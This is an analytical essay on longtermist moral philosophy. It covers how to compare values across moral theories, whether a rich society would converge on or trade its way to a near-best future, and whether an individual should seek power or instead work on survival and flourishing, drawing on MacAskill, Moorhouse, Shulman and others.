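Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. A theory that scores all options equally can never affect a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point with its two scores as coordinates. Theories that score both options equally lie on the diagonal. A theory that gives the options −4 and 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one that gives them 3 and 4. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories at equal distances have equal variances. The argument assumes ordinary straight-line distance, and another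 definition of distance leads to fixing the range instead of the variance.

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. If someone starts from complete uncertainty and becomes very slightly more confident in a theory, their decisions should improve by that theory's standards, and by the same amount whichever theory it is. Given some assumptions about what complete uncertainty involves, only variance normalisation has this property. If we count only the chance of changing a decision and ignore how much the change is worth, the argument supports a different method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation because the most natural version of each argument supports it. Armstrong was less encouraged by earlier work with the same three philosophers, and writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that it failed "in a certain sense".

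Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also raise the objection to their own approach that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps it should have little influence. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare.

A further technical difficulty is that variance depends on how options are counted. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe two theories that each have a variance of 54 across four options. Counting one option as two, with no morally important difference between them, changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need new units. MacAskill and his coauthors propose giving every option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its weight. Tarsney (2019), criticising a voting rule that also relies on such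 sizes, doubts that there is a natural way to assign them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, calls the proposal ad hoc.

### What the theories have in common

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend variance normalisation only when there is no other basis for comparing theories. They consider two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. It seems obvious that human lives have the same value on both, and that more is at stake on the second. But if both theories must have the same range of value, a person who starts to care about animals may have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as before. Equalising the variance causes a similar distortion.

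This reasoning favours pairwise comparison for the safe and ambitious options, because all three theories are forms of utilitarianism with a great deal in common. But it is hard to decide which common element should set the unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate this problem with prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a life's value is its length in years on a utilitarian theory and the square root of its length on a prioritarian one. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old is worth 9 on the utilitarian theory and 1 on the prioritarian one, which implies an exchange rate of 9 to 1. Giving them to a 64-year-old is worth 9 and about 0.54, which implies a rate of about 17 to 1.

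The comparison between the safe and ambitious options can also depend heavily on how value is matched across theories. Suppose the worst future scores −1,000,000 instead of −10,000 on the theory that is bounded only above. If the theories agree about bad things, the best future scores 1,000,000 on the unbounded theory, and the ambitious option is about ten times as good as the safe one. But it might seem equally natural to give common-sense utopia the same value on all three theories. The best future would then score only 8,000 on the unbounded theory, and the ambitious option would be far worse than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse match the theories on bad things because the unbounded theory and the one bounded only above agree about bad things at every scale but diverge about good things as the amounts grow.

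Pairwise comparison can also let one theory dominate. With the original scores, the ambitious option wins if a person has more than about 8% credence in the unbounded theory and divides the rest equally among the others. Some philosophers reject a comparison for this reason. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord disagree, and point out that nobody reasons this way about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would matter less.

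### Doing without comparisons

Some philosophers think moral theories are never comparable, and John Broome thinks they almost never are. A person who agrees could follow the theory they find most credible, an approach known as My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson, who once defended it, now argues that it can recommend plans that are worse according to every theory the person takes seriously.

Suppose someone finds two theories equally credible and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. They will then choose between two options. The first scores 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other, while the second scores 4 on both. My Favourite Theory always recommends the first option. But whichever theory is true, the argument has only a 60% chance of supporting it, so the expected value of this policy is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Always choosing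 the second option would guarantee 4.

Variance normalisation leads to the same bad choices if it considers only the two options available at the time, because it then always picks the option that the more credible theory favours. Here it would pick the safe option, which two of the three theories favour. Gustafsson argues that any approach that avoids comparing theories will either fail in cases like this or let options that are no longer available affect the decision. But he also thinks that exchange rates between theories seem arbitrary, so comparing theories has a problem too.

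### What remains of Shulman's argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that, under the two methods they find most plausible (variance and pairwise comparison), the difference between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded theory than on either bounded one. If so, someone unsure which theory is correct should let the demanding theory dominate when choosing between options that are all better than extinction, rather than act as if morality were undemanding.

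Suppose someone has equal credence in the unbounded theory and the theory bounded above and below. One project adds a percentage point to the chance of common-sense utopia instead of extinction. Another adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of a best feasible future instead of common-sense utopia.

| Project | Gain on the bounded theory | Gain on the unbounded theory |
|---|---|---|
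| Utopia instead of extinction | 0.008 | 0.000001 |
| Best future instead of utopia | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

If the best future counts equally on both theories, preventing extinction is about 67 times as good as aiming for the best future. If the best future counts 10,000 times as much on the unbounded theory, as in the pairwise method, aiming for it is about 56 times as good as preventing extinction. So any version of Shulman's argument that relies on undemanding theories is inconclusive until we settle how to compare value across theories.

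The version based on convergence is much more secure. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every gain on that theory by the same number, so it can't change which of two gains is larger. If, on every theory a person finds credible, protecting a convergent world does more good than correcting one factor in a hyper-fragile world, it also does more good on any weighted average of those theories. Shulman's own examples are of this version.

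The exchange rate can still affect which disruptions are most worth preventing. For example, a world on course for a best feasible future might instead go extinct or settle permanently for common-sense utopia. Preventing extinction gains 1 on both theories. Preventing the permanent utopia gains 0.2 on the bounded theory and almost 1 on the unbounded one. If the permanent utopia is one and a half times as easy to prevent, preventing extinction is still the better choice when the theories have equal weight, but not under the pairwise method.

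## A rich society with many moral views: would reflection and trade lead it to a near-best future?

Whether non-fragile worlds are likely depends largely on how much the three forces Shulman names can achieve: better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a society with all three would reach a near-best future. The society they imagine has survived the arrival of superintelligent AI, nobody is poor and everyone can get excellent advice, but people still hold many different moral views.

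Even if few possible futures are near-best, people could reach one by aiming for it, so it matters how many would try. Most people with power might come to hold the right moral view and act on it. Or a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, might do so and bargain with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think widespread convergence is unlikely, and that trade by such a minority is the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

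Both routes depend on people who want to do whatever is best and would change course if they discovered a mistake. Someone who helps the poor because they care about the poor would carry on even if they learned that something else mattered more, so they have no reason to look for moral errors that nobody has noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the desire to do whatever is best is rare today, and that most people want more of the various things they like, including their own power.

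### What better advice could settle

Some moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. Superintelligent advisers could resolve both kinds and make much more progress in ethics than humans have. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulations of their own reflection, with every simulation covering millions of years.

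In *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026), Michael Dickens predicts that discovering facts could eventually remove almost all moral disagreement. For example, he thinks there is a fact about whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one, though he has no idea how to find it out. The answer would matter a great deal to a society deciding whether to fill galaxies with copies. He also expects classical and negative utilitarians to stop disagreeing once people can compare experiences directly.

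But Dickens makes some large exceptions. He cannot see how any investigation could show that only experiences are good or bad, or that all beings' experiences matter equally. He thinks the second claim implies the total view of population. He suspects that people resist the total view because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and hopes that someone can prove it. So even on his account, facts alone might not resolve some of the disagreements with the highest stakes.

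*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites research in moral psychology as evidence that people from different cultures can reach similar ethical conclusions if they have the same evidence and reason in the same way. Superintelligent advisers could give everyone in a society the same evidence, but people might not all reason in the same way, since they could choose advisers with different training and personalities. *Bounded Morality* (2026) describes how even people who share the same values can disagree. Their time and attention are limited, so one person considers many aspects of a situation briefly while another examines a few in depth. Abundant computing power should reduce such disagreements.

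People would also have to want the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme rather than whether it is misguided. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. An adviser could explain the arguments, but that might work no better than explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters.

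The advice might also be bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant warned that AI systems could be much worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming, because developers can't quickly check philosophical answers during training. They might even hold philosophy back by making poor arguments sound convincing. Another participant replied that AI systems had been pretty good at philosophy so far, and that philosophers, unlike scientists, don't have to wait for experiments.

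### The record of moral progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, they model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for 10,000 times as long would leave them 100 times as far apart. But this model leaves out a pull towards the truth. If each step also took both walkers a small fraction of the way towards the same place, the distance between them would eventually stop growing.

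History might show whether there is such a pull. Over the past few centuries, many countries have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women more rights, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, finds a general shift towards secular values and self-expression as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work.

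However, people with modern Western values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends on a beach at sunset, each of whom sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them. The trend also has other explanations. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, the world might have converged on authoritarian values instead. Liberal values might have spread because they suit economies that depend on human labour, and economies would no longer depend on it after superintelligent AI. People also often conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that philosophers who cite growing agreement as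 evidence of objective moral truth also need a genuine history of how that agreement came about.

The trend itself is also disputed. A study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite but have not checked, finds that Western countries and the rest of the world have diverged over the past 40 years on issues such as divorce and homosexuality. Society has also regressed by some moral standards. A total utilitarian might regret the decline in family size, since the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, is another example of regress.

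Even if past progress was real, the process that ended slavery might not correct several of the errors that could spoil common-sense utopia, because those errors concern beings who cannot or would not protest. Much of past progress happened because oppressed people protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. Engineers could also design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain.

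### If there is a moral truth, and if there is not

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against widespread convergence is meant to hold whether or not morality is objective. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, better reasoning should help people discover those truths. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the truth to seem strange, even alien, to most people, who might then have little desire to act on it.

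Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. Internalists think it does, in which case people might avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices, much as someone might avoid a lecture on how much to give to charity. Externalists think it doesn't, in which case society might discover the truth and not act on it, like the many people who already believe they should give more to charity but don't.

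*Against Coercion* (2026) likewise distinguishes recognising an obligation from being forced to fulfil it, since people can break moral laws but not physical ones. Yet it also concludes that an AI system that was a genuine moral agent would follow any objective moral values that exist, whatever its designers wanted. That conclusion needs a further reason to expect such a system to act on the values it recognised.

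An unsigned early draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, raises the further doubt that humans may not be well placed to find the moral truth at all. Human preferences depend heavily on higher intelligence having evolved in monkeys rather than in bees or lobsters, and it would be lucky if they were close enough to the correct ones. The draft also gives a good reply, which is that rational minds might converge on moral truth as strongly as they do on mathematical truth, in which case their starting preferences would not matter. Perhaps anyone who has certain experiences can see that they are good. Even then, a society that never tried the best experiences could miss almost all the value.

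Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, the view that one outcome is better than another if a person prefers it, or would prefer it after ideal reflection. For a subjectivist, convergence means that other people's reflection leads them to the same preferences as your own. Among philosophers who discuss idealised preferences, Michael Smith has some confidence that fully rational people would come to want the same things, while David Sobel doubts it.

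MacAskill and Moorhouse share Sobel's doubts because ethics has many "free parameters", meaning questions that reflection alone may not settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians must still agree on which experiences contain the most happiness and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If no fact determines which pleasure is best, the two utilitarians have little to guide them to the same choice among an astronomically large number of options. They may also reflect in different ways. One might trust intuitions while the other prefers simple theories, and a subjectivist who insists that one method is objectively correct brings back the kind of standard subjectivism was meant to avoid.

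How much these differences matter depends on how quickly value falls as people move away from the ideal. Suppose two people disagree about five parameters. If each disagreement reduces the value by 10%, each person's ideal world is 59% as good as the best possible world by the other's standards (0.9^5). If each disagreement halves the value, that falls to 3%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect value to fall steeply, because they think the vast majority of experiences are less than half as valuable as the best for the same resources. That is much easier to believe than the thousandfold differences about which MacAskill and Assadi were agnostic, but the argument against convergence depends on this assumption.

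In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they are trustworthy, well tested and willing to change their values in response to good arguments. Adelstein, who wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks people would probably refuse to create a vast population of barely happy beings even if they learned that morality required it. He thinks AI systems could be far more conscientious, because evolution did not shape them and their designers can train them to be moral.

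If there are moral truths, Adelstein expects such AI systems to find them and produce an optimal world. If there are none, he expects a compromise between the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. His proposal addresses the problem of weak motivation better than the problem of free parameters. Without moral truths, the systems would still have to decide whose reflection counts and how to conduct it.

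### Does wealth make people generous?

Wealth could make the problem of motivation less serious. Most people want some things for themselves and some things for others. Selfish wants usually satiate faster than altruistic ones, because a second house adds less to a person's life than the first, while there is nearly always someone else to help. As people grow richer, they are therefore likely to spend a growing share of their money on others.

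To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a person's utility is 1,000√x + y, where x is the dollars they spend on themselves and y the dollars they spend on others. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 500/√x, which falls to 1, the value of a dollar spent on others, when x is 250,000. So this person keeps the first $250,000 and gives away the rest. They would give away none of a $200,000 income, but 99.975% of a $1 billion income. Someone who cares only a hundredth as much about others would keep the first $2.5 billion, but still give away 99.75% of $1 trillion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the people who decide society's future to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, so even very weak altruism could lead them to give away most of their resources.

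Existing billionaires don't yet show much sign of this. Their total wealth is about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This is an indirect estimate, based on the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022 and the fact that billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. MacAskill adds in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay published by Forethought, that billionaires give a barely larger fraction of their wealth than middle-class people do.

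The 6% figure may make billionaires look more selfish than they are. They reinvest most of their income, and a footnote to the Forethought essay estimates that giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. On those figures, they spend between $50 billion and $200 billion a year on themselves and save at least $550 billion. How they eventually use those savings matters more than this year's donations. The low rate of giving is also compatible with the model, since a person with very weak altruism would keep the first few billion dollars. But it provides no evidence that greater wealth will make people generous.

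MacAskill and Moorhouse's more basic objection is that selfish wants need not satiate. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more monuments than their rivals. Very rich people would probably spend most on whichever of their wants satiate most slowly, and these could be selfish or come from a mistaken ideology. Altruists who care about the distant future might come to own most of the world's wealth, because they have a reason to invest more and consume less. But patient people can also be selfish or wrong about what is good, and the most important decisions might come before their investments have had time to grow.

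A rich society might not reach a near-best future if nobody tried to do what was best, even though trade between self-interested people made the whole world richer when hardly anyone had set out to do that. People have little selfish reason to create more happy lives, and may have a selfish reason to create digital servants whose lives go badly. The best experiences might also be available only to minds very unlike ours, in which case people who wanted good experiences for themselves would not pursue the best ones.

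### Trade between moral views

Moral trade lets people with different values all get more of what they want. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved.

On a cosmic scale, the gains from trade could be huge. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority who would be satisfied with something like a common-sense utopia, and a minority of total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach. The majority loses almost nothing by its own standards, and the utilitarians lose only one galaxy in about 20 billion. Each group gets a future it considers nearly ideal, even if the utilitarians are a small minority.

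Adelstein suggests a similar division, in which current human values could govern nearby space while distant regions produce as much value as possible. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse mentions a similar possible trade between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who think a great future must be radically different. Many other differences could make trade worthwhile, such as different attitudes to risk or delay. Superintelligent AI could help by enforcing contracts and finding deals that people would otherwise miss.

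The Milky Way trade works because the majority needs only limited resources to get everything it wants and doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. If it wanted the other galaxies left untouched, giving up each one would be a loss. The majority might also vote to ban what the minority values. And if only a few people held power, there might be nobody among them to bargain for the correct moral view.

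Trade is much harder between two views on which value grows in proportion to resources. If each side controls half the resources and they don't trade, each gets half of what it wants. They can do better only by producing a "hybrid good" that both value highly. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. If each side considers this society 80% as good as its own ideal, using all the resources for it gives each side 0.8 instead of 0.5. If each considers it only 30% as good, both do better without the trade. Even a hybrid that both sides considered as good as their own ideal would only double what each gets, from 0.5 to 1.

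Similar moral views may gain the least from trade. Two religious groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have no hybrid outcome that would satisfy both, though either might reach a good deal with an environmentalist. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best are in much the same position, so converging on nearly the same view could make bargaining harder.

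How good the future is on a linear view therefore depends heavily on the share of resources the view's supporters control before they trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a rough guess that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear wants is about ten times their share of the population. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists would make up about one in 100 of the people with those wants. Many of those altruists might also have the wrong moral view.

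Wealth can also make bargaining harder, though Shulman lists the two together. People who are not yet very rich mostly want things they can get enough of, so an early agreement could give them most of what they want using few resources. Once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants grow in proportion to resources and are much harder to satisfy. People might also accept a fair procedure early on that they would later reject, because nobody yet knows what they will want after long reflection.

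### Paying for what everyone values a little

Trade between people with linear wants looks more promising in more recent work. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, starts from the idea that people may share some values even if each cares more about something else. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Everyone values a galaxy of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of some good that everyone shares, such as civilisations of flourishing people, and nobody values copies of anyone else. Acting separately, they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something a thousandth as valuable to them, which is 1,000 times better by everyone's standards.

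In general, if there are N people and each values the private good r times as much as the shared one, the agreement multiplies what each person gets by N/r. This gain can be far larger than any two groups could get from a hybrid good, and it doesn't require anyone to be very altruistic.

Davidson and colleagues add ordinary personal consumption to the model and compare three societies with total wealth of $100 trillion. People in these societies value copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

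| Society | Ordinary consumption | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination is difficult because everyone would prefer the others to pay. A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would remove this temptation, but one stubborn or unpredictable person could block it. If 90% were enough, each person would have a reason to hope that enough others would sign without them. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Davidson and colleagues therefore think a government that can tax people is the best solution they know of.

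Davidson and colleagues also consider a stranger solution, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many beings who reason as you do, your decision to pay for a shared good is evidence that they will pay too. Free-riding would then make no sense, because deciding not to pay would be evidence that the others won't either. This works only for people who accept a controversial theory of rational choice, and Davidson and colleagues disagree about how large the gains would be.

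The model's results also depend on what people want. Someone who always spends a fixed share of their resources on moral causes won't spend more when coordination makes each dollar achieve more. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that people today behave roughly like this, since they rarely change how much they give when they learn that some charities are extremely effective. If everyone spent 6% of their resources on the best possible cause and the rest on things of no moral value, the future would be worth 0.06 on a linear view.

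The model also doesn't guarantee that people would choose the right shared good. Someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Humans might agree to create societies of happy humans when other kinds of minds could flourish far more, or to punish wrongdoers excessively. So even if trade reduces the need for strong altruism, people still have to converge at least a little on something very valuable.

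### Threats

People who can bargain can also threaten. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

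Threats that people carry out could be much worse. A footnote to the Forethought essay considers a future in which executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things count equally, and the other 99% goes to the best possible use, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future on different moral views. The middle column covers the case where people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

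| Moral view | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling; joint aggregation; bad things don't weigh heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling; joint aggregation; bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling; separate aggregation | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value is linear; bad things don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, probably unlikely | Unlikely |
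| Value is linear; bad things weigh heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The right-hand column seems too optimistic about separate aggregation. Bad things can happen without threats, and in the earlier example a single star system full of them kept an otherwise perfect civilisation from being mostly great. But the moral public goods model gives some reason to be more optimistic about linear views.

A commenter on MacAskill's summary asked whether moral realists should still worry about threats, since more intelligent people would presumably be better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. But a selfish person could make a threat without being mistaken about morality, knowing exactly how bad the threatened outcome would be and using that knowledge to demand more. Threats might also be hard to prevent. Existing laws against extortion don't rule out every threat that could destroy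 value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether people with very different values could agree on a stable system that did. They say they haven't studied the problem in much depth.

### MacAskill's changing estimates

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. Some of these arguments about convergence and trade later led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them more closely he lowered it slightly, to 5–10%. In his summary for Forethought, he attributes his optimism mainly to the chance that a minority will find the right moral view and trade with everyone else. He sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering, which he calls a big caveat.

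Adelstein is gloomier about a future under human control. He guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10% of an optimal world. If humans keep control, he expects an unguided world, which he guesses would be worth less than 10% of the compromise and so less than 1% of the optimal world, where MacAskill started. Dickens gives no figure. He expects altruists to resolve most of their disagreements, and worries more that the people in control will not be altruists. None of these estimates comes from a calculation, so the tenfold gap between Adelstein and MacAskill mostly shows how much room there is for judgement.

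MacAskill's figure is an average, so it doesn't show how likely non-fragile worlds are either. The average is 5–10% if that share of worlds reach the optimum and the rest are nearly worthless. In that case, Shulman's argument is strong unless fragile worlds have only a few factors. The average is also 5–10% if every world achieves that share of the possible value because a small group of altruists controls the same share of the resources, but then no world is non-fragile.

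The draft *Should we expect moral convergence?* considers a way around this uncertainty. Philosophy is so difficult that perhaps nobody should put the chance of convergence below 1%, and even a 1% chance would give most people enough reason to favour preventing extinction. But the draft questions relying on a probability set this high only because a lower one would seem overconfident. It leans more towards admitting that we have no idea whether people will converge, and investing heavily in both survival and improving the futures that follow.

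## One person with a billionth of the world's power: gain influence or improve everyone's chances?

If near-best futures are rare and few other people will aim for the right one, it may seem that you should gain as much power as possible, because only you would use the world's resources as your values require.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, each person should want to be dictator of the universe. But reading a book, falling in love or even getting indigestion might slightly change that person's values. The only safe dictator would then be the person exactly as they are now, and their values might change even in the time it takes to make a plan. Carlsmith does not hold this view, but thinks some common assumptions about AI push people towards it.

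In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a milder version of the inference and reject it for nearly everyone. Their main reason resembles Shulman's argument for concentrating on non-fragile worlds.

### Who would converge with whom

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three scenarios. Each assumes good conditions, in which nothing prevents people from reflecting and then acting on their conclusions.

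- No convergence: beings with different preferences almost never come to share the same moral view and act on it.
- Human convergence: humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AI systems generally do not converge with humans.
- Broad convergence: a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems all converge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think human convergence is less plausible than it looks, though many people believe in it or in a narrower version that covers only their compatriots, their co-religionists or people much like themselves. If the target is very narrow, the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead them all to it, so something about the world would have to make them converge. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or having a good experience might incline a being to believe that the experience is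 good. But either of these would probably influence aliens and AI systems too, so broad convergence and no convergence are both more likely than convergence among humans alone.

Carlsmith also doubts that humans will converge, and uses Shulman's example of classical utilitarians who disagree about which pleasure is best. Carlsmith calls the hope that humans will avoid such splits a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

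In a footnote to the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one possible defence, that all humans might share a common target because they favour experiences that attract them and dislike those that repel them. They reply that people already value experiences that do not attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, and that some people seek out sad films or punishing exercise that others avoid. Some readers of a draft instead expected that, after reflection, they would want other people, especially people like themselves, to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever.

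Like their wider argument against convergence, this one assumes that value falls steeply as a future departs from the ideal. The influence of experience might also be less universal than they suggest, since an AI system without experiences could not learn what is good from experience. But that would separate beings with experiences from those without, and many aliens would be in the same group as humans.

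### The arithmetic of a hundredfold rise

Suppose you have a billionth of all global power, about eight times an equal share among 8 billion people. With no convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. This fraction is ten times your share of power because you might get to influence a major decision or trade with people who want other things. If you spent your life seeking power and increased your share a hundredfold, the future would be worth a millionth of what it would be under your full control. The gain is 0.000001 − 0.00000001, or just under a millionth.

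The essay's example with broad convergence assumes that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million, to their product. Raising Flourishing by one part in a million adds slightly less, 0.8 × 0.000001. The essay concludes that someone who devoted their life to either problem could do more than this, and therefore more than they could by seeking power.

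The essay offers no evidence for that judgement. In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano roughly guessed that one more person could preserve one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which is about five times the required improvement in survival. But his guess and MacAskill's are both intuitions that a person could reasonably doubt.

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might still occupy our part of the universe. MacAskill thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and that even if all life on Earth died, aliens would have about an even chance of eventually settling here. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might do 75% less good than it seems. That assumption is more reasonable under broad convergence, the scenario in which many aliens reach the same moral view as humans. An AI takeover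 might also be less of a loss in that scenario if the AI systems later reflected under good conditions. Broad convergence therefore weakens part of the case for survival work, but not the case for improving Flourishing.

Even without that discount, the two plans gain almost exactly the same amount on the essay's figures, so the better one depends on which scenario is more likely, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give no probabilities. The illustrative table leaves out human convergence and shows how much a person would have to raise the chance of survival to do as much expected good as they would by increasing their own power a hundredfold.

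| Probability of broad convergence | Rise in survival needed | Rise needed if preventing extinction does 75% less good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 230,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 260 |

At 1%, few people could expect to do enough. But the table keeps Flourishing under broad convergence at 10%, which is too low if broad convergence is unlikely and MacAskill's overall estimate of 5–10% is right. Without convergence the future is nearly worthless on these figures, so broad convergence has to supply almost all of the 5–10%. If it is only 10% likely, Flourishing there must be between 50% and 100%. The lower probability and higher Flourishing cancel out, so before any discount for replacement civilisations, anyone who puts overall Flourishing at 5% needs to raise survival by only about 1 in 50,000, however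 likely they think broad convergence is.

MacAskill's conclusion is therefore less sensitive to the probabilities than it first appears, but it depends on his overall optimism. If someone puts overall Flourishing at 0.1% and thinks convergence is very unlikely, the required rise is about 1 in 1,000, and seeking power could easily be the better plan.

### What full control is worth

The calculation also assigns a value of 1 both to the future you would create with all the power, in the case of no convergence, and to a best feasible future, in the case of broad convergence. Your future could fall well short of the best even by your own standards, because you could make mistakes or lose interest in your original aims. If full control would achieve only half of what was possible, the gain from seeking power would also halve, which helps MacAskill's case.

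It is harder to say whether the best future matters equally in both scenarios. If it matters ten times as much without convergence, every required rise in the table becomes ten times as large. For someone who thinks the good is whatever they would want after reflection, what is good is connected to whether people converge. If there is a moral truth that all kinds of beings would come to accept, that person may end up wanting something quite different from what they would want otherwise. Convergence seemed to avoid this problem earlier, on the assumption that whether people agree does not change what is good.

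MacAskill's second reason for focusing on broad convergence is of this kind. If convergence is real, he thinks he would probably end up with strong preferences about what happens on a cosmic scale, and if it is not, he would probably want something closer to common sense. He therefore cares more about what happens if convergence is real. The essay calls the common-sense preferences "scope-sensitive", but the argument only makes sense if they are less sensitive to scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this reason "much more debatable" than the first.

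This argument gives other people a reason to discount the scenario with no convergence only if they expect their own preferences to behave the same way. A person who would want galaxies full of happy beings in either case has no such reason. Someone who would find the moral truth alien and unappealing might even care less about broad convergence, and the same argument would then favour seeking power.

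People with modest wants have little need for great power. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who only needs their own part of the universe to go as they wish and the rest to avoid anything morally repugnant. Such a person could expect a great future while controlling almost none of it. Another person might want things that others could provide with little sacrifice, and could get them through trade. Moorhouse thinks these positions may be less tenable than they first appear, but not hopeless.

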